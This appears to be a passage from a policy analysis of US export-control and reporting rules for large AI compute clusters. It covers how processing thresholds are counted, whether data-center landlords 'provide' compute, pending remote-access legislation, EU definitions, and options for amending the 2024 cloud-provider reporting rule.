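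"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

1. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.
2. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800.
3. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. For GB200s the figure is about 300, which would draw roughly 0.6 megawatts at Abilene's rate.

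This is a very low threshold for frontier training. On the 8-bit count, the cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal was about 67 times higher, and 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But the Bureau also wanted to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

A company can't stay under the threshold by spreading a service over several buildings. The Bureau adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company that served a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo would be over the threshold if the two sites were linked in this way.

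Shared buildings raise the opposite difficulty. Suppose two unrelated cloud companies lease cages in the same Osaka building, and each rents out 400 H100s, or about 6.3 million TPP, to a Chinese customer. If the limit applies to the whole building, the combined total of about 12.7 million exceeds it, though neither company may know about the other's rental. Only the colocation operator deals with both, and it may not know who their customers are. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on how computing power is added up for the threshold, and this case seems a good reason to do so.

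Neither Canadian case needs a license under the new provision. The chips are in Virginia, and Canada is not a listed country.

### Whether a landlord "provides" compute

Suppose instead that a Japanese cloud company keeps 11,000 H100s in a colocation facility in Osaka and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory. The rented chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the seller of the chips would have needed a license if it knew of the plan. The test is what happens in the data center, so it doesn't matter whether the cloud company or its landlord "provides" the computing.

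The landlord's role matters more if plans for the data center change after the chips arrive. The Bureau states in the preamble that "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get a license if the data center starts serving a listed company above the threshold. A landlord is the owner or operator of a data center, and it arguably gives its tenant's customers "indirect" access to computing power.

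The narrower reading is better. "Other party making the transfer" implies that the owner and operator are also covered because they make a transfer. In the export regulations, a transfer is a change, within a foreign country, in who uses an item or what it is used for. The cloud company makes that change when it accepts the Chinese customer, while the landlord just continues to supply power and cooling. Morrison Foerster also writes that later changes of use are covered whether or not "the person possessing the item" took part in the original sale. The landlord does not possess the chips in any ordinary sense.

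A landlord that knew of a violation could itself breach General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations, which forbids anyone to "store" or "otherwise service" an exported item with such knowledge. Housing and cooling a tenant's chips for rent comes close to both. The same "high probability" standard of knowledge applies, so the landlord could not safely ignore obvious signs of a violation. The 2024 proposal has no similar rule, because it puts no duty on a company that is neither a provider nor a reseller.

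Landlords might also suffer from a tenant's violation they knew nothing about. A data center that was already serving listed companies has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, or it will "face future export restrictions". If the Bureau applied those restrictions to the whole building, other tenants might be unable to bring in new chips.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about such earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule materially narrows the Bureau's old position on rented computing power without entirely overturning it. In the trade press, Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the effect as much closer scrutiny of sales to "third-party data centers", a phrase that fits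 cloud companies better than landlords.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In a dispute over the meaning of "provide", a landlord could argue that the Bureau's reading deserves less deference because others chose the words. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, so the Bureau can still settle the meaning in the text.

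### Asking one company about the others

The Bureau's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered data centers whose ownership and operation were divided among several companies. The rule, a worldwide system of chip licenses that the Bureau never enforced and has now formally rescinded, let approved data centers import chips without a license for each shipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the owner of the chips was to apply for this approval. The Bureau recognized that different companies might own the building, guard it, own the computers, protect them from hackers and use them. An applicant who could not vouch for everything had to name the other companies and might have to get written assurances from them.

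*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* describes the most generous approval as one for data centers that own their computing capacity, so a colocation operator with no chips would not have been the applicant. But the operator might still have had to confirm in writing who guarded the building and who could enter it. That division of labor seems sensible, because each company would be responsible for the facts it knew.

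The Bureau did something similar in a rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026). The rule offers case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for NVIDIA's H200 and weaker chips. To qualify, the exporter must describe the recipient's customer checks and the physical security of its site, and list any intended remote users of IaaS who are based in, or have a parent in, China or seven other places. If the exporter doesn't know who these users are, it must ask the recipient or another party to the deal that does.

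In both rules, the Bureau could demand this information because someone was seeking its permission. That basis doesn't cover a company that has already installed its chips in Virginia, because the company isn't seeking permission.

### Bills on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would regulate the connection between a foreign user and the chip. It would let the Commerce Department control "remote access" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a term that broadly means a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location. The House passed an early version in 2024, but it died in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to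 reintroduce it.

The bill could cover more than the November rule, including the use of a chip in Texas by someone in Beijing, since that chip and its user are also in different places. It would also give the Department firmer authority for what it has already done overseas.

Such a definition applies whether the foreign user rents the chips or owns them. In both Canadian cases, an engineer who logs in from Toronto is using the chips remotely. The Department would still have to decide by regulation which users and purposes need a license, and Canadians are unlikely to be its main concern.

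It is harder to say whether a landlord could be responsible. A landlord that supplies only a building doesn't give anybody access to a computer. One that sells internet transit carries the connection, but so does every telephone company between Toronto and Virginia. The Department would probably put the duty on whoever issues the passwords, which in both cases is the laboratory. The CLOUD AI Act, a 2023 bill that did not pass, might have covered more landlords, because it was aimed at Americans who provide "support" for the remote use of AI chips by companies in China or Macau.

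### The European definitions

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, defines cloud computing services and data center services separately, which the Commerce Department did not do. Under the directive, a cloud computing service gives customers on-demand access to a pool of shareable computing resources. A "data centre service" covers structures for housing, connecting and running computer equipment, and the facilities for "power distribution and environmental control".

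Colocation in the EU fits the second definition almost perfectly. A wholesale lease usually fits too, because the landlord supplies the hall, power equipment and cooling. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the servers or whether a pump counts as a computing resource.

The definition less clearly covers powered shells, because the tenant supplies most of the power equipment and all the cooling, so the landlord's service may lack half of what the definition describes. The tenant would not be covered either if it used the site only for itself, since the directive's introductory text excludes in-house data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A data center like Meta's Hyperion, if built in Europe, might be excluded for the same reason, though this is arguable because Meta leases the buildings.

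NIS2 requires data-center companies above a certain size to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it doesn't require them to verify their tenants' identities or report training runs. The directive shows that a legislature can define a data-center operator in one sentence, but it provides no evidence about how well operators would report on their tenants.

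Another European law, the revised Energy Efficiency Directive, is closer to a register of sites. It requires the energy performance of data centers to be monitored and reported, with the first reports due on 15 September 2024 (HWG LLP, 2024). The European Commission is to publish energy and water figures from these reports every year. The duty starts at 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, or about 625 H100-equivalents at Abilene's rate, which happens to be close to the threshold in the November export rule. It also covers sites that companies run for themselves. A regulator could use such a register to find the large sites, but would learn little about who is using the chips inside.

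The table applies the four approaches to both cases. For the NIS2 row, the sites are in the EU.

| Approach | 11,000 H100s in colocation | 50,000 GB200s on a leased campus | Duty on the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cluster proposal | No cluster report; possibly a report on the model | Laboratory reports, if it is a covered US person | None |
| November 2026 export rule | Not covered | Not covered | Probably none, unless it knows of a violation |
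| Remote Access Security Act | Could be covered, if the Department wrote such a rule | Could be covered, if the Department wrote such a rule | Probably none |
| NIS2 | Operator covered | Landlord covered, except probably in a powered shell | Security measures and incident reports |

### What an operator can see

A duty on landlords would be useful only if they had something to report. They know more than their leases might suggest.

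A landlord knows who signed the lease, who guarantees the rent and often who backs both, because its lenders want to know whether the tenant can pay it for fifteen years. It could name a foreign tenant's beneficial owners with little extra work, but it may know much less about the tenant's customers, as under CoreWeave's lease.

A wholesale landlord normally meters electricity use, and the total gives a rough upper limit on the computing done. A hall that draws 117 megawatts could hold enough modern chips to perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The landlord would need to know the type of chip to calculate the limit properly, since older chips do less computing per watt.

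The pattern of a tenant's power use can reveal more than the total. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes swings of tens of megawatts when thousands of chips in a training run paused or restarted together. Chips that answer users' questions tend to draw more power when people are awake. A landlord with fast enough meters could often guess whether a tenant was training a model or serving users, but batteries can smooth out the swings, as can software that keeps idle chips busy.

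A landlord may never see a serial number, but it should be able to tell an AI cluster from a bank's back-office systems because it admits the deliveries and designs the cooling around the hardware. Fifty thousand GB200s arrive as roughly 700 racks, each weighing more than a ton.

The landlord can't see the workload because the tenant holds the passwords and runs the internal network. It doesn't know how many operations a training run has used, what data went into it or what the finished model can do. Most of the proposed training report consists of such details, so a landlord that had to file one could fill in the tenant's name and address but would have to ask the tenant for nearly everything else.

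The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the 2024 proposal because even cloud providers can't see what their customers run. If so, landlords can't either. But the objection applies more to the content of the work than to its scale. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using and how heavily, which is why Heim, Egan and colleagues thought it could recognize a large training run. A landlord can judge how heavily the chips are being used only from the electricity meter.

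A landlord could tell the government that a Canadian company has a 100-megawatt AI cluster in a certain building. This would be useful because satellite images show the building but not who rents it. The government could also check the landlord's report against the tenant's own report and the chip seller's records. If the tenant is a foreign company with no staff in the United States, the landlord may be the only American business that the Department can easily question or fine.

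A landlord's report is much less useful when the tenant is a cloud company. Applied Digital's subsidiary could report only that CoreWeave rents its halls, which is already public. The relevant foreign customers are CoreWeave's, so CoreWeave would have to identify them.

### Three ways to amend the 2024 definition

The Department could add data-center services to the definition by borrowing the European wording, treating anyone who houses computers and provides power and cooling as an IaaS provider. This would cover both colocation and wholesale leases. It would not cover self-owned sites, or perhaps powered shells.

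This amendment would also apply to many businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The operators of some 5,000 American data centers would have to ask who owns even small tenants, such as a dental-records company renting half a rack. The Department would also have a weak legal case, because it can't widen the 2021 order's definition by regulation. This amendment is the worst of the three, although it is the simplest to draft.

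**A separate duty for landlords of large sites** would leave the definition of IaaS unchanged. Anyone who supplied, for example, 20 megawatts or more to one customer's computers would have to verify the customer's identity and tell the Department if the customer was foreign or had foreign owners. At Abilene's ratio of H100-equivalents to megawatts, 20 megawatts could run about 25,000 H100-equivalents, which would take a little under four months to perform 10^26 operations.

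A power threshold suits landlords because their contracts specify power capacity, whereas they may never know their tenants' total processing performance (TPP). It would cover the campus case and exclude Los Angeles County's 870-kilowatt hall. It might also exclude the colocation case, since 11,000 H100s draw perhaps 15 megawatts. The Department could lower the threshold, but that would cover more ordinary server halls.

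Large cloud companies rent many of the biggest halls, and it would be pointless to make landlords confirm the identity of a tenant like Microsoft. The Department could exempt leases to companies that are IaaS providers themselves. It would also need to add up leases by related tenants, or a laboratory could stay under the threshold by leasing 15 megawatts from each of two landlords. Even a well-drafted definition would not cover a foreign laboratory that bought its own building.

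One option is to **add a duty for whoever holds a large cluster**. This would revive the 2024 cluster proposal but apply it to any cluster in the United States above the threshold, whoever owned it, so the Canadian laboratory could not avoid the duty by holding the chips in its own name. Colocation, leases, powered shells and self-owned sites would all be covered in the same way. The duty would also remove most of the advantage of moving chips to a finance company on paper, because the laboratory would still be using them.

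Few companies would have to report. When the Bureau proposed its thresholds in 2024, it expected no more than 15 companies to meet them. The number would be higher now, but still very small compared with 5,000 data centers. Most would be American, however, and many people would call their reports a needless burden if the aim is only to identify foreigners. The Department could limit the duty to clusters with a foreign owner or user, but every holder would then have to work out whether it had one.

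The holder also has the most reason to conceal its activity. A laboratory that wanted to keep a training run secret could decline to file, and no cloud provider would be there to reveal the omission. A possible remedy, drawing on the 2025 approach to divided data centers, is to have the holder report, name its landlord and chip lessor, and get written assurances from them about what they can see. This would make use of what landlords know without treating them as cloud companies.

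This option looks like the best of the three for frontier training, provided the IaaS rule stays in place for rented chips. It would need new authority from the President or Congress, at least for the foreign holders. The Department would also have to keep revising the threshold. A cluster needs about 40,000 GB200s to reach 10^20 16-bit operations per second, and that number will fall with each new generation of chips.
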